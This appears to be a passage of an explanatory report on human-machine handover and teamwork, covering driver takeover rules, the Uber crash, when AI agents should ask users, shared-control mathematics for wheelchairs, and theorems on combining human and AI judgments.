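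The United Nations regulation also requires the car to check that someone is available to take over. It must make a transition demand if the driver leaves the seat for more than a second or unbuckles the seat belt. It also looks for signs that the driver is available, such as blinking or deliberate head movements, and must treat the driver as unavailable unless it has detected at least two of these signs in the last 30 seconds. In that case it gives a warning, and makes a transition demand if the warning lasts 15 seconds.

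During a transition demand, the driver can switch the system off only by overriding it through steering, braking or accelerating while holding the wheel, or by holding the wheel while the car confirms that she is attentive. The car must then show her that the system is off. These rules make it less likely that the system will switch off because a hand is resting on the wheel, leaving nobody driving.

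But to pass the test of attention, the driver only needs to have her eyes pointed towards the road or a mirror, or her head towards the road. She could pass without having noticed the lorry beside her. The car must also switch off films and other entertainment on its own screens when it makes a transition demand, but this doesn't affect the phone in her hand, which the driving studies suggest is a bigger problem.

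Whether the evidence supports the 10 seconds depends on what the driver has to do. It is several times the average take-over time. Zhang and colleagues describe one earlier review that judged 10 seconds adequate and another that considered anything under 7 seconds too short for a fully distracted driver. They say their analysis cannot establish a safe time budget because it concerns averages and does not cover the quality of control.

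The timing rules appear to be unchanged since 2023. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, summarises four later supplements in *UN R157* (2022), and none of the summaries mentions a change to the transition demand. A proposed fifth supplement concerns only which vehicles the regulation covers (GlobalAutoRegs, *UN R157*, 2026). The United Nations (2026) has also circulated a separate draft regulation on automated driving systems, but it is not yet in force because governments have six months from 30 July 2026 to object.

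### The Uber crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. The car was driving itself, with one employee at the wheel to take over if necessary. In its 2019 report on the crash, the US National Transportation Safety Board describes a handover that failed at nearly every step.

The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was roughly 100 metres away. But the software repeatedly reclassified her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, and discarded her earlier movements each time, so it could not predict that she would cross the car's path. Its designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. With 1.2 seconds left, the software determined that a collision was imminent, but Uber had programmed it to wait a second before braking,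 to prevent unnecessary emergency stops. The alert sounded 0.2 seconds before the impact, too late for anyone to respond.

The operator could have seen Herzberg without an alert but was looking at a phone until about a second before the crash. The Safety Board named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber for assessing risk inadequately, supervising operators poorly and lacking measures against complacency.

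Uber's design made the operator's attention almost the only protection against software mistakes. The company had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own system was driving. Some months earlier, it had also stopped putting a second employee in each car. Cameras recorded the operators, but managers rarely checked the recordings. Bainbridge had explained 35 years earlier why a person in this job would probably stop paying attention. The phone made matters worse, but a rule against phones would not by itself have made hours of uneventful watching a reasonable safeguard.

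### When should an AI agent stop and ask?

An office AI agent can usually wait for an answer, which removes much of the time pressure, but its designers still have to decide when it should hand a decision to its user. *AI and the ironies of automation* applies Bainbridge's argument to people who monitor office agents. It is an opinion piece, but the comparison is reasonable, because users who no longer do the work also lose practice and know less about its current state.

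A simple calculation shows when asking is worthwhile. Let *p* be the chance that the agent's next action is wrong, *q* the chance that the user would catch the mistake, *L* the cost of the mistake and *c* the cost of interrupting the user. The agent should ask when

*p* × *q* × *L* > *c*.

Suppose an agent is about to delete some customer records. There is a 2% chance that it has chosen the wrong ones, and restoring them would take 500 minutes. If the user would catch the mistake 80% of the time, asking the user first saves an average of 8 minutes, which justifies a 3-minute interruption. If the agent is only renaming a draft, and a mistake would take 5 minutes to fix, it should go ahead without asking.

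The user's attention also matters. If the agent has asked so many questions that the user now catches only 20% of mistakes, asking about the deletion saves 2 minutes on average, which is less time than asking takes. The deletion is still as risky as before, so going ahead without asking is not a good option either. The designer would do better to cut the number of trivial questions or make the deletion reversible.

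The weak point of this calculation is that the agent may badly underestimate *p*, its chance of error. It then won't ask when it most needs to, just as a car that misreads the lane markings won't sound an alert. It is safer to require approval for actions that have serious consequences and are hard to undo, however confident the agent is.

Mozannar and colleagues (2025) at Microsoft built *Magentic-UI*, an agent that lets users edit its plan, asks permission before actions that may be hard to reverse, and can ask for help. On a benchmark that included finding information online, the agent completed about 30% of tasks alone and 52% with help from a simulated user. The simulated user was another language model with extra information about the tasks, so the result shows that good answers help an agent but doesn't show whether a busy person could supply them.

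Anthropic's *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* (2026) reports that, in real use, new users of its coding agent let it act without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in. This could be a sensible division of work, but the figures don't show whether they interrupted at the right moments or what they missed, and Anthropic was studying its own product.

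When an agent does ask, the user, like the driver, has to catch up on the task. Suppose the agent has been moving customer records to a new database for two hours and stops with the message "Conflict found. Continue?" The user can't answer sensibly without searching through the agent's work. A more useful message would say that 4,000 of 6,000 records have moved, that 12 customers have two different addresses, and that the agent proposes to keep the newer one. It should also say whether the user can undo that choice later and what the agent will do if nobody replies.

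A designer could test such messages by stopping the agent at known points, some just after a planted mistake, and asking users to resume the work. The test should record how long they take to reply and, as with drivers, whether they understood the situation and made the right decision.

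## Is there a mathematical theory of shared control?

In shared control, a person and a machine steer at the same time instead of handing control back and forth. A smart wheelchair, for example, can combine its user's joystick commands with commands from its own route planner many times a second, so that neither fully determines where it goes. A good theory of shared control would predict how well the person and machine will perform together before anyone builds the machine. Engineers have had such a theory for more than half a century for the simpler case of a person controlling a vehicle that has no planner.

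### The crossover model

Suppose a pilot is keeping an aircraft's wings level in gusty air. She watches the error, which is the gap between the actual angle and the one she wants, and moves the stick to reduce it. McRuer and Krendel (1974), in *Mathematical Models of Human Pilot Behavior*, describe laboratory versions of this task. An operator watched the error on a screen and moved a stiff stick between thumb and forefinger, while a computer simulated the vehicle. When the simulated vehicle responded differently to the stick, the operator behaved differently too:

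| The stick set the vehicle's | The operator moved the stick in proportion to | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Position | The error added up over time | 0.18 s |
| Speed | The error | 0.14 s |
| Acceleration | How fast the error was changing | 0.43 s |

The operator made up for the differences between vehicles, so operator and vehicle together behaved in much the same way each time. The crossover model describes this joint behaviour:

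*Y*(operator) × *Y*(vehicle) = (ω / *s*) × e^(−τ*s*)

- *Y*(operator) is the operator's transfer function, a formula for how the error on the screen becomes movement of the stick. *Y*(vehicle) does the same for how the stick moves the vehicle. Multiplying them puts one after the other.
- *s* is the variable that engineers use in such formulas. Dividing by *s* means adding up over time.
- ω is the crossover frequency, in radians per second. It sets how strongly the pair corrects an error.
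- τ is the effective delay in seconds, and e^(−τ*s*) means that everything happens τ seconds late.

The vehicle moves at a speed equal to ω times what the error was τ seconds earlier. If ω is 4 and τ is 0.2, a one-degree error makes the wings roll back at four degrees per second, starting 0.2 seconds later.

The model predicts when the pair will become unstable. If the pilot's corrections arrive too late, the wings have already swung the other way, so she makes the swing worse. Engineers measure this lag as an angle, with 360 degrees for one full swing back and forth. At the crossover frequency, the correction is as large as the error, so a lag of 180 degrees there would keep the swing going forever. The phase margin is how far the actual lag at that frequency falls short of 180 degrees.

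Adding up over time always causes a lag of 90 degrees. The delay adds ω × τ = 4 × 0.2 = 0.8 radians, or about 46 degrees, which leaves a phase margin of 180 − 90 − 46 = 44 degrees. At 4 radians per second, 44 degrees corresponds to 0.19 seconds, so a radio link that added another 0.2 seconds of delay would make the pair unstable.

This also shows why the operator of the search drone could not keep it steady over a link with a half-second delay. The link would bring her total delay to about 0.7 seconds. To keep a margin of 44 degrees, she would have to cut her crossover frequency from 4 to about 1.1 radians per second, which is too slow to counter gusts.

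The model also predicts how well the pair can follow a moving target. With the same figures, the error is about an eighth of the swing if the target swings back and forth every 12.6 seconds. If it swings every 1.6 seconds, the error is a third larger than the swing, so the operator would have a smaller error by not moving the stick at all.

The delays in the table are rough, since McRuer and Krendel estimated them by eye from the recordings. The first comes from a relatively untrained person and the rest from one pilot. But the model as a whole draws on experiments by many investigators. McRuer and Krendel also match the simplified vehicles to real tasks, which include controlling the pitch, roll and heading of aircraft, the attitude of spacecraft, and the speed, heading and lane position of cars.

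In *Measuring Human Performance with a Parameter Tracking Version of the Crossover Model*, Jackson later evaluated a system for NASA that measured operators by continuously estimating the model's parameters. In *A Control Theoretical Adaptive Human Pilot Model*, Tohidi and Yildiz (2022) extended the crossover model to vehicles whose behaviour is uncertain and tested their version against experimental data.

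The crossover model applies to a person who continuously corrects an error they can see. MathWorks, whose engineering software includes the model, warns that it is valid only around the crossover frequency and not for sudden jumps in the target. McRuer and Krendel use other models for such jumps and for displays that show the target as well as the error. Engineers must also estimate ω and τ for each task because both change with the vehicle.

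Most importantly, the crossover model does not specify what should happen when the human and the machine choose different routes. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare describe the human and the vehicle as "modeled as a team", but the vehicle does not choose where to go. A smart wheelchair has a planner that does, and its choice can differ from the user's.

### When two safe commands make a crash

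Pete Trautman, a roboticist who was then at the research company Galois, tried to build a theory for this harder case. Trautman (2015), in *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments*, starts from the usual method of sharing control, linear blending, which takes a weighted average of the two commands:

*u*(team) = *K*(human) × *u*(human) + *K*(machine) × *u*(machine)

Here *u* is a command, such as a direction or speed, and the two weights *K* add up to 1. Designers of smart wheelchairs have based the weights on many factors, such as how reliable the user seems or how confident the planner is in its route.

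Averaging can turn two good decisions into a bad one. Suppose a wheelchair is approaching a pillar that covers positions −0.6 to 0.6, in metres to the right of the centre line. The user steers left, to −1. The machine steers right, to +1. Either would pass safely. If the user has a weight of 0.75 and the machine 0.25, the wheelchair goes to

0.75 × (−1) + 0.25 × 1 = −0.5,

and hits the pillar. The same happens with any weight for the user from 0.2 to 0.8. Outside that range, the wheelchair passes safely, but one party has almost complete control.

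Trautman (2017), in *A Mathematical Theory of Human Machine Teaming*, argues that no acceptable team should fail like this. He proposes what may be called the lower-bound condition: a team should never do worse than either member would alone. In terms of loss,

*L*(team) ≤ min{ *L*(human), *L*(machine) }.

This condition is slightly weaker than complementarity because a tie is enough. The box inspector's team fails it, since the machine did better alone. Trautman wants the condition to hold however complex the surroundings are, and however unreliable the person, the machine or the machine's model of the person is. For example, if that model is wrong, the team should still do as well as the machine alone.

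### Choosing the most probable joint path

Trautman proposes replacing the average with the most probable combination of paths for the user, the machine and whatever is moving around them, given everything the machine has observed. The machine takes the first step of its own path in that combination, then repeats the calculation with new observations. Trautman later calls the approach "interacting random trajectories".

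Write *h* for the user's path, *m* for the machine's and *w* for the paths of people and objects nearby. The machine looks for the values that maximise

*A*(*h*, *m*) × *p*(*h*) × *p*(*m*, *w*).

The term *p*(*h*) is the probability that the user wants to take path *h*, given the joystick readings so far. The term *p*(*m*, *w*) is high for paths that get the wheelchair through the crowd safely and efficiently. *A* measures how well the user's and machine's paths agree. Trautman uses

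*A*(*h*, *m*) = exp( −(*h* − *m*)² / 2γ ),

which is 1 when the paths are the same and falls towards zero as they separate. A small γ (gamma) demands close agreement, while a large one tolerates more distance.

The calculation includes the surroundings because people react to a wheelchair as it reacts to them. Trautman had worked on robots that move through crowds. If such a robot predicts everyone's movements without considering that people will make room for it, it may find no safe path through a dense crowd and stop. Roboticists call this the freezing robot problem.

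### Why blending is a special case

Trautman proves that this rule reduces to linear blending under two assumptions. The proof is short enough to follow in full.

1. Assume that the user wants exactly what the joystick indicates. Then *h* is a known number, and the machine only has to choose *m*.
2. Assume that the machine's model has a single peak. More precisely, it is a Gaussian, or bell curve, centred on the machine's own preferred position *r*, with variance *v*. The surroundings now matter only through their effect on *r* and *v*.
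3. The machine then maximises exp( −(*m* − *h*)² / 2γ ) × exp( −(*m* − *r*)² / 2*v* ). This is the same as minimising (*m* − *h*)² / γ + (*m* − *r*)² / *v*.
4. At the minimum, the slope is zero, so (*m* − *h*) / γ + (*m* − *r*) / *v* = 0. Solving for *m* gives

*m* = [ *v* / (*v* + γ) ] × *h* + [ γ / (*v* + γ) ] × *r*.

This is a weighted average of the two commands. The user's weight is *v* / (*v* + γ), so the user gets more control when the machine is less certain (a large *v*) or when the designer demands close agreement (a small γ). The weights of 0.75 and 0.25 in the pillar example correspond to *v* = 1.5 and γ = 0.5.

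The second assumption causes the crash. A single bell curve centred on +1 treats −0.5 as a moderately good position, when in fact there is a pillar there. A better model would have two narrow peaks, one for each way round. Suppose the machine gives the left a weight of 0.3 and the right 0.7, and each peak has a standard deviation of 0.1. With γ still at 0.5, the positions compare like this:

| Position | Agreement with the user | Height of the machine's model | Product |
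|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| −0.5 | 0.78 | About 0.000001 | About 0.000001 |
| +1 | 0.018 | 0.70 | 0.013 |

The machine goes left with the user, although it would have gone right by itself. It never considers −0.5 seriously.

The two-peaked model can also correct a user's mistake. Suppose the user steers to −0.4, towards the left part of the pillar. Blending can only produce positions between −0.4 and +1, so its only safe positions are on the right, where the user did not want to go. With two peaks, the product is about 0.21 on the left and 0.10 on the right, so the machine passes the pillar on the left, at about −0.99.

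Trautman gives a thought experiment in which the operator knows more than the robot. The robot has to get past a crowd waiting for a lift, and its best route seems to be on the right. When the lift's bell rings, the robot does not know what the sound means, but its operator realises that the right is now the worst way to go and steers left. A robot that has kept both routes in its model can follow the operator, whereas a linear blend starts from the right-hand route alone.

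Trautman also objects that some more elaborate kinds of blending count the same evidence twice. The machine infers the user's goal from the joystick, plans a route to it, and then averages that route with the joystick command. Trautman would instead sample several paths the user might want, work out what the machine should do for each, and weight the results by each path's probability. He proves that this approaches the full rule as the number of samples grows, but he doesn't measure how much double counting harms performance.

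### What the theorems establish

Trautman's main theorem is that linear blending is "suboptimal" in agreement, safety and efficiency if the model of either the user or the machine has more than one peak. This wording is too strong because, as he acknowledges, blending is still optimal when the user's most likely path and the machine's happen to lie close together. The proof supports only the weaker claim that blending is not optimal in general.

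"Optimal" here just means most probable under the machine's own model, which is a good guide to safety only if the model is accurate. If the sensors miss a glass door on the left, the most probable path may go straight through it.

Trautman's 2017 definition lets the designer make the weights depend on anything. A blend could therefore give the user a weight of 1 whenever the user's command is safe, and it would get past the pillar. Its limitation is that no choice of weights can produce a third option, such as −0.99 when the user steers to −0.4.

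Someone still has to choose γ in Trautman's approach, although he criticises designers for choosing weights by rules of thumb and says that his approach never needs them. In the original pillar example, raising γ from 0.5 to 4 makes the product 0.30 on the left and 0.42 on the right, so the machine would overrule a user who was steering safely. Probability theory determines the best path only after the designer has chosen a model.

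### Switching is a different problem

Trautman extends the argument beyond steering. He points out that switching control, in which either the person or the machine has full control, is linear blending with weights of 0 and 1. He therefore counts autopilots, playbooks, handovers and ordinary decision aids as linear methods, and says such methods do not reliably meet the lower-bound condition.

The algebra is right, but the pillar example does not apply to a system that switches. Such a system never averages, so it would send the wheelchair to −1 or +1, and both are safe. It can fail only by following the wrong party at a given moment, for example by switching halfway round the pillar, which might cause a collision.

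Choosing the wrong party is a serious problem, and it made the inspector's team perform worse than the machine. But a better model of joint paths would not obviously fix it. The inspector needs to know which boxes the machine is likely to get wrong, and the two judgments can't be blended because there is no intermediate answer between "sound" and "defective".

### The lower-bound condition is a requirement

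Trautman argues that teams *should* meet the lower-bound condition. He says his approach meets it "under a variety of circumstances" and cites the 2015 paper for proof. Its theorems show that blending is a special case and is not optimal in general, but none of them shows that a team using the new rule will always do at least as well as its better member.

A general theorem would be hard to get. Suppose the user steers left and the machine steers right, only one direction is safe, and nothing the system can observe indicates which. Any fixed rule will crash in one of the two possible situations, even though one of the members would have been safe alone. So without further information, no system can do at least as well as its better member in every case.

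Matching the better member on average is easier, because the system can follow whichever member is better overall. But this requires knowing in advance which member that is, including in conditions that nobody has tested. A "no-free-lunch" theorem sets a related limit on combining people's judgements with an AI's.

Trautman writes that a general version of his bound will need "at least two advances". One is a way to estimate how large a team's errors will be in situations outside the data its models learned from. The other is a way to make that estimate depend on the stresses the team is under, such as a denser crowd or a less reliable operator. He hopes to borrow from learning theory, the mathematics of how well a trained model performs on new data. He also sketches an extension to one operator with many machines.

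For its narrow task, the crossover model shows how much extra delay a pilot and aircraft can tolerate. A wheelchair designer cannot yet calculate in the same way how crowded a corridor can get before the user would be better off steering alone.

### Wheelchair tests

The 2015 paper included no experiments, but Trautman and others soon ran some. The abstract of *Probabilistic vs linear blending approaches to shared control for wheelchair driving* (2017) reports that the probabilistic method was safer than linear blending, particularly for novice users.

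A second test found less of a difference. In *Comparing shared control approaches for alternative interfaces*, Ezeh, Trautman and colleagues had people drive a simulated wheelchair along a tight corridor, across an open space and through a narrow doorway. They drove with a joystick, switches around the head, and a "sip-puff" switch, which the user works by sucking and blowing. The researchers analysed results from ten people, all able-bodied, who drove once in each condition. The table gives the average number of collisions.

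| Interface | No help | Probabilistic method | Linear blending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sip-puff switch | 29.0 | 5.4 | 9.4 |
| Head switches | 8.6 | 2.2 | 1.3 |

Blending and the probabilistic method both prevented most collisions with the sip-puff switch and the head switches, but neither significantly improved driving with the joystick. The probabilistic method averaged fewer collisions than blending with the sip-puff switch and more with the head switches. The sip-puff results for blending varied widely between people (standard deviation 14.1), so one or two bad drives could account for much of the difference with that switch. Ezeh and colleagues conclude that the two methods performed similarly overall.

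One likely reason is that they used a good linear blend. It gave the planner more weight as the wheelchair got closer to an obstacle. At close range, that weight was so high that the blend almost switched control to the planner, which avoids the dangerous middle weights of the pillar example.

Ezeh and colleagues say that the probabilistic method is, in theory, as safe as the route planner it uses. They attribute the remaining collisions to their planner's coarse grid, whose squares were about as large as the clearance the wheelchair needed in tight places. They also set γ by trial and error.

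### Robot Trajectron V2

The wheelchair experiments modelled what the user wanted as a single bell curve around the current command, or took the command literally. Song, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Robot Trajectron V2*, criticise this simplification and use a model with several peaks. Their controller applies Bayes' rule:

*p*(intent | command, context) ∝ *p*(command | intent) × *p*(intent | context).

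The last term is a prediction of where the user is heading, based on recent movement and a map of goals and obstacles. A neural network makes this prediction and can give several possible directions at once. The term before it allows for noise in the user's commands. The controller combines the two, then searches for the most probable path that doesn't hit anything.

Twenty-six novices used a keyboard to steer a simulated robot past obstacles to a target, in 20 trials with each method. They reached the target in 97.3% of trials with the new controller, compared with 94.6% when they steered alone. Collisions fell from 5.4% of trials to zero. However, in 2.7% of trials with the controller, they used up their 100 commands before reaching the target, which never happened when they steered alone. In some of these trials, the controller blocked the way the user wanted to go or held the robot near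 the wrong target.

So, compared only with the person, the team met the lower-bound condition for success and collisions but not for unfinished trials. The controller by itself reached a goal without a collision in all 100 simulated runs, but any goal counted because it had no information about which one a user would want. That makes it a poor baseline for a task with only one correct target.

Song and colleagues also tested the controller with monkeys that steered using brain implants, which give much noisier commands than a keyboard. When an obstacle stood in the way, two monkeys succeeded in 71.5% of trials with the controller's help and 42.0% without it. When the obstacle appeared partway through, one monkey succeeded in 79.4% with help and 57.1% without.

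Then the researchers moved the target while the robot was on its way. The same monkey did worse with help, succeeding in 67.4% of trials compared with 79.7% without it. By the time the monkey changed course, the controller's confidence in the old target was often high enough to override the new commands. The team clearly failed to meet the lower-bound condition on this task.

These experiments cannot show whether the probabilistic approach beats linear blending, because none of them included a standard linear blend. The only other form of assistance was tested in the keyboard experiment. It added forces that pulled the robot towards likely goals and pushed it away from obstacles, and people using it had slightly more collisions than they did alone. In the monkey experiments, the new controller also took full control for 0.15 seconds whenever a command was about to cause a collision, so some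 of its success may have come from switching control.

Some earlier controllers handle a change of mind by returning control whenever the user's command differs from the machine's by more than a set amount. Song and colleagues reject this because a large difference may be noise from the interface. They prefer to train the model on each user's own movements and let it adapt during use, but they have not tested either idea. With the moving target, returning control would probably have helped, because the monkey did better without assistance.

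## When can a human and an AI judge better together than the better of them alone?

When an inspector and a machine disagree about whether a box is defective, the team can combine the evidence behind their answers, even though it can't average the answers themselves. Either judge may be almost sure or little better than guessing. A rule that takes the strength of their evidence into account can sometimes make fewer mistakes than either of them alone. The size of the improvement depends on how good each judge is alone and how often the same things mislead both.

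### Two noisy judges

Signal detection theory describes how well a judge can tell two kinds of cases apart. Engineers developed it for radar, and psychologists later used it to study perception. The theory models the inspector as giving each box a private score for how defective it looks. Defective boxes score higher on average, but dim light and other disturbances, called "noise", make the scores vary, so some good boxes score higher than some defective ones.

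The inspector's sensitivity, *d*, is the gap between the average scores of defective and sound boxes, divided by the standard deviation within each group. A judge with a sensitivity of 0 is guessing. Suppose that half the boxes are defective, that the scores in each group follow bell curves with the same spread, and that the inspector sets her cutoff halfway between the two averages. Her accuracy is then Φ(*d*/2), where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve below a given value. A sensitivity of 1 gives an accuracy of 69%, and 1.5 gives 77%.

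To combine two judges, we also need their noise correlation, *r*, which is how closely their scores rise and fall together among boxes of the same kind. Glare that makes a sound box look dented to both the inspector and the machine raises *r*. Error correlation is a different measure, which depends only on whether their final answers are wrong on the same boxes. The two correlations tend to rise together, but their values can differ greatly.

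The best way to combine the scores takes four steps to derive.

1. Rescale both sets of scores so that the noise has a standard deviation of 1, then add them with weights *w*(H) for the human and *w*(M) for the machine.
2. The gap between the averages for defective and sound boxes is now *w*(H) × *d*(H) + *w*(M) × *d*(M). The variance of the noise is *w*(H)² + *w*(M)² + 2*r* × *w*(H) × *w*(M).
3. The team's sensitivity is the gap divided by the square root of that variance. It is highest when *w*(H) = *d*(H) − *r* × *d*(M) and *w*(M) = *d*(M) − *r* × *d*(H).
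4. Putting these weights back in gives

*d*(team)² = [ *d*(H)² + *d*(M)² − 2*r* × *d*(H) × *d*(M) ] / (1 − *r*²).

No other rule can do better with bell curves of this kind. The table shows the result for an inspector with a sensitivity of 1 and a machine with a sensitivity of 1.5. Its last column gives the team's sensitivity if someone combines the scores as though the noise were independent.

| Noise correlation | Inspector's weight, if the machine's is 1 | Best team sensitivity | Sensitivity if they assume independence |
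|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 1.80 | 1.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.53 | 1.49 |
| 2/3 | 0 | 1.50 | 1.42 |
| 0.9 | −0.58 | 1.70 | 1.33 |

If the inspector's noise and the machine's were independent, the team would be about 82% accurate, compared with 77% for the machine alone. At a correlation of 0.5, nearly all of that gain disappears. At a correlation of two thirds, which is the ratio of the inspector's sensitivity to the machine's, the gain is zero. This can happen when the machine has all of the inspector's evidence and more.

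The gain returns at higher correlations. At a correlation of 0.9, the inspector's score mostly measures the noise she shares with the machine, so subtracting part of her score from the machine's removes more noise than information. A computer can do this easily, but few workplaces would use an inspector this way.

The best combination is never worse than the better judge, but the formula describes only what is possible for someone who knows both sensitivities and the noise correlation. As the last column shows, someone who wrongly assumes the noise is independent already does slightly worse than the machine alone at a correlation of 0.5.

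Doing better together also depends on having the scores and not just the answers. The inspector is right on 80% of boxes and the machine on 90%, and combining their scores could raise accuracy to about 94% if their noise were independent. If they report only "sound" or "defective", the best rule when they disagree is to follow the machine, which gives 90%.

People don't combine evidence as well as the formula does. In *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, 80 people had an average sensitivity of about 1.78 when they worked alone. Those who then got a less sensitive aid averaged about 1.60, although they could have kept their own level by ignoring it. Those who got a more sensitive aid averaged 2.00, or 2.48 if they also received feedback.

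### A theorem about calibrated judges

Few workplaces know the noise correlation between their staff and their software. The judges' confidence might at least be calibrated, meaning that 80% of the boxes a judge calls 80% likely to be defective are defective. It would be convenient if a fixed rule, such as averaging the probabilities or following the more confident judge, could then combine their judgments safely.

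Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, studied fixed rules that turn judges' calibrated probabilities into answers to yes-or-no questions. They call a rule reliable if it is never less accurate than the *least* accurate judge. This is a much weaker requirement than Trautman's lower-bound condition, which compares the team with its better member. They proved that every reliable rule follows the same judge every time, except when another judge is completely certain.

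The proof builds a situation in which a given rule fails. Take the rule of averaging the probabilities and calling a box defective if the result is above 50%. Suppose the inspector gives a box an 80% chance of being defective and the machine gives it 40%. The average is 60%, so the rule calls the box defective and overrules the machine. Here is a batch of 170 boxes in which that is always a mistake:

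| Boxes | Truth | Inspector's probability of a defect | Machine's probability of a defect | Rule's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Sound | 80% | 40% | Defective (wrong) |
| 120 | Defective | 80% | 100% | Defective |
| 20 | Defective | 100% | 40% | Defective |

Both judges are calibrated. The inspector gives 150 boxes an 80% chance of being defective, and 120 of them are. The machine gives 50 boxes a 40% chance, and 20 of them are defective. Judging alone, the inspector makes 30 mistakes and the machine makes 20. The rule makes 30, as many as the inspector and 10 more than the machine.

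If we add a second batch with the judges' roles swapped, the inspector and the machine each make 50 mistakes over all 340 boxes, and the rule makes 60. Following the more confident judge gives the same answers here, so it also does worse than either judge alone.

The general proof works the same way. If a rule sometimes goes against the inspector, Peng and colleagues construct a batch in which doing so is a mistake. If it also sometimes goes against the machine, they construct a second batch in which that is a mistake, then combine the two. This construction can fail only if there is one judge the rule never goes against.

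The exception for certainty exists because a calibrated judge who says 0% or 100% is always right, even when the other judge disagrees. A rule can therefore follow one judge by default and let the other overrule only when certain. Peng and colleagues suggest working this way, with one party deciding and the other catching obvious errors. Confidence of 95% is not enough, because a judge who is right in 95% of such cases may still be wrong in most of those where the other judge disagrees. In practice, people and machines are sometimes wrong when they report certainty, so even this exception is not guaranteed to hold.

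The theorem covers only fixed rules for yes-or-no questions, scored by whether each answer is right or wrong. If the judges instead give probabilities, scored by squared error, averaging them is never worse than the worst judge.

### Why the theorem and the formula agree

The formula implies that a team is at least as good as its better member. This is compatible with the theorem because the formula assumes the team knows more. Besides each judge's calibration, which describes that judge separately, it uses the noise correlation, which describes how the judges behave together.

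Someone with records of both batches would notice that whenever one judge said 80% and the other 40%, the box was sound. A rule based on those records would get all 340 boxes right. In another factory with equally well-calibrated judges, the same pair of probabilities could mean that the box was always defective, so the probabilities alone aren't enough to tell whether a box is sound.

Peng and colleagues point to two things that make combining judgements work in other settings: independent errors, and data on how the judges behave together. If three jurors are each right 70% of the time and err independently, their majority verdict is right 78% of the time, an example of the jury theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. But nobody can ensure that a person and an AI err independently, especially if the AI learned from human decisions.

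### Learning who is better at what

"Learning to defer" uses such data to decide who should handle each case. In a simple version, a program learns from past cases that include the person's answer, the machine's answer and the correct answer. For each new case, it estimates how likely each is to be right and passes the case to the person if she is more likely to be right than the machine. Madras and colleagues published an early method in 2018.

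Suppose half the boxes have intact labels and half have torn ones. The machine is wrong on 5% of the intact boxes and 30% of the torn ones, while the inspector is wrong on 20% of the intact boxes and 10% of the torn ones. Judging every box alone, the machine has an error rate of 17.5% and the inspector 15%. If the machine judges the intact boxes and the inspector judges the torn ones, the error rate falls to 7.5%, even though neither has become better at judging a box.

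Kate Donahue and colleagues studied this source of gains in 2022, in work that Ferrario (2026) summarises in *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*. They divided cases into regions and assumed that, within each region, the team's error rate lies between the human's and the machine's. The team can then achieve complementarity only if each member is better than the other in some region. If the machine is at least as good as the human everywhere, the team can at best match the machine in each region, so the team cannot do better overall.

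When each member is better than the other on some cases, the team can outperform both without always relying on the better one. If the team's error rate were 8% on intact boxes and 14% on torn ones, it would average 11%, which is still lower than the inspector's 15%.

A team's error rate does not have to lie between its members' error rates. In the Gaussian model, two independent judges can do better together than either does alone on boxes of the same kind, because their noise partly cancels. Deferring a case to one judge discards whatever the other knew about it.

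To find the regions where the human or the AI judges better, a team needs past cases with known answers. The no-free-lunch theorem shows that comparing how confident they sound is not enough. A new version of the machine may be good at different things, in which case the old records would no longer describe it.

Ferrario's work uses a stricter standard than most of the field. It compares the team with an imaginary oracle that picks the better answer in every case. At least one of the two judges was right on 980 of the inspector's original 1,000 boxes, so the oracle would score 98%. A team that only chooses between its members' answers cannot beat the oracle, but a team estimating a price can beat it by, for example, averaging guesses of £90 and £110 when the true price is £100. Ferrario suggests the oracle may be a suitable standard where the stakes are high, but it seems more useful as a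 measure of how much a team could still improve.

### Combining answers with a model of both judges

A computer can also combine both judges' evidence on every case. *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2022) presents a statistical model that does this. People and image-recognition programs sorted 4,800 pictures, blurred by varying amounts of noise, into 16 categories such as "bear" and "oven". The programs gave a probability for every category, whereas people chose one category and rated their confidence as low, medium or high.

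The model assumes both judges start from hidden scores for each category, like the inspector's private scores. Using pictures with known answers, it estimates how good each judge is, how people turn their scores into words like "medium", and how strongly the noise is correlated. It then uses Bayes' rule to calculate the most probable category for each new picture.

Human and machine scores had a noise correlation of about 0.4. Two people had one of about 0.7, and two programs between 0.65 and 0.75. These differences matter. For two equally good judges, the formula simplifies to

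*d*(team) = *d* × √( 2 / (1 + *r*) ),

so a correlation of 0.7 raises sensitivity by about 8%, while one of 0.4 raises it by about 20%. The pictures that fooled the programs were often easy for people, and the reverse was also true.

Steyvers and colleagues use "complementarity" to mean that a person and a program do better together than two people and better than two programs, not just better than each member alone. This comparison is useful to an employer who could hire a second inspector instead of buying a machine. Mixed pairs usually did well by this standard, particularly with very noisy pictures. But a person paired with AlexNet, an older and weaker program, did not always beat two people.

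Under their theory, more correlation hurts a mixed pair only while the correlation is below the ratio of the weaker judge's ability to the stronger one's. This ratio is the two-thirds turning point in the inspector's table.

*Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* (Yáñez, Luo and colleagues, 2025) replaces the Bayesian model with logistic regression, which multiplies each member's answer by the member's confidence and a weight learned from past cases, then adds up the results. If the members fit the Gaussian model and report their confidence on the right scale, this is the same weighted sum as in the formula.

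Researchers gave neuroscientists and three language models 100 tests in which they had to tell the real summary of a study from one with altered results. The models were slightly more accurate than the people, but adding a human improved every team of models, and a person helped a model more than a second model did. When the researchers ignored how confident each team member was, teams with a human no longer had a clear advantage. But in a test on noisy pictures, taking confidence into account made no difference to mixed teams.

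Yáñez and colleagues used versions of Llama 2, a language model that is now old. They chose models that were not the best available because a much stronger machine may leave a person with little to add. As models improve, the same method could give the human almost no weight.

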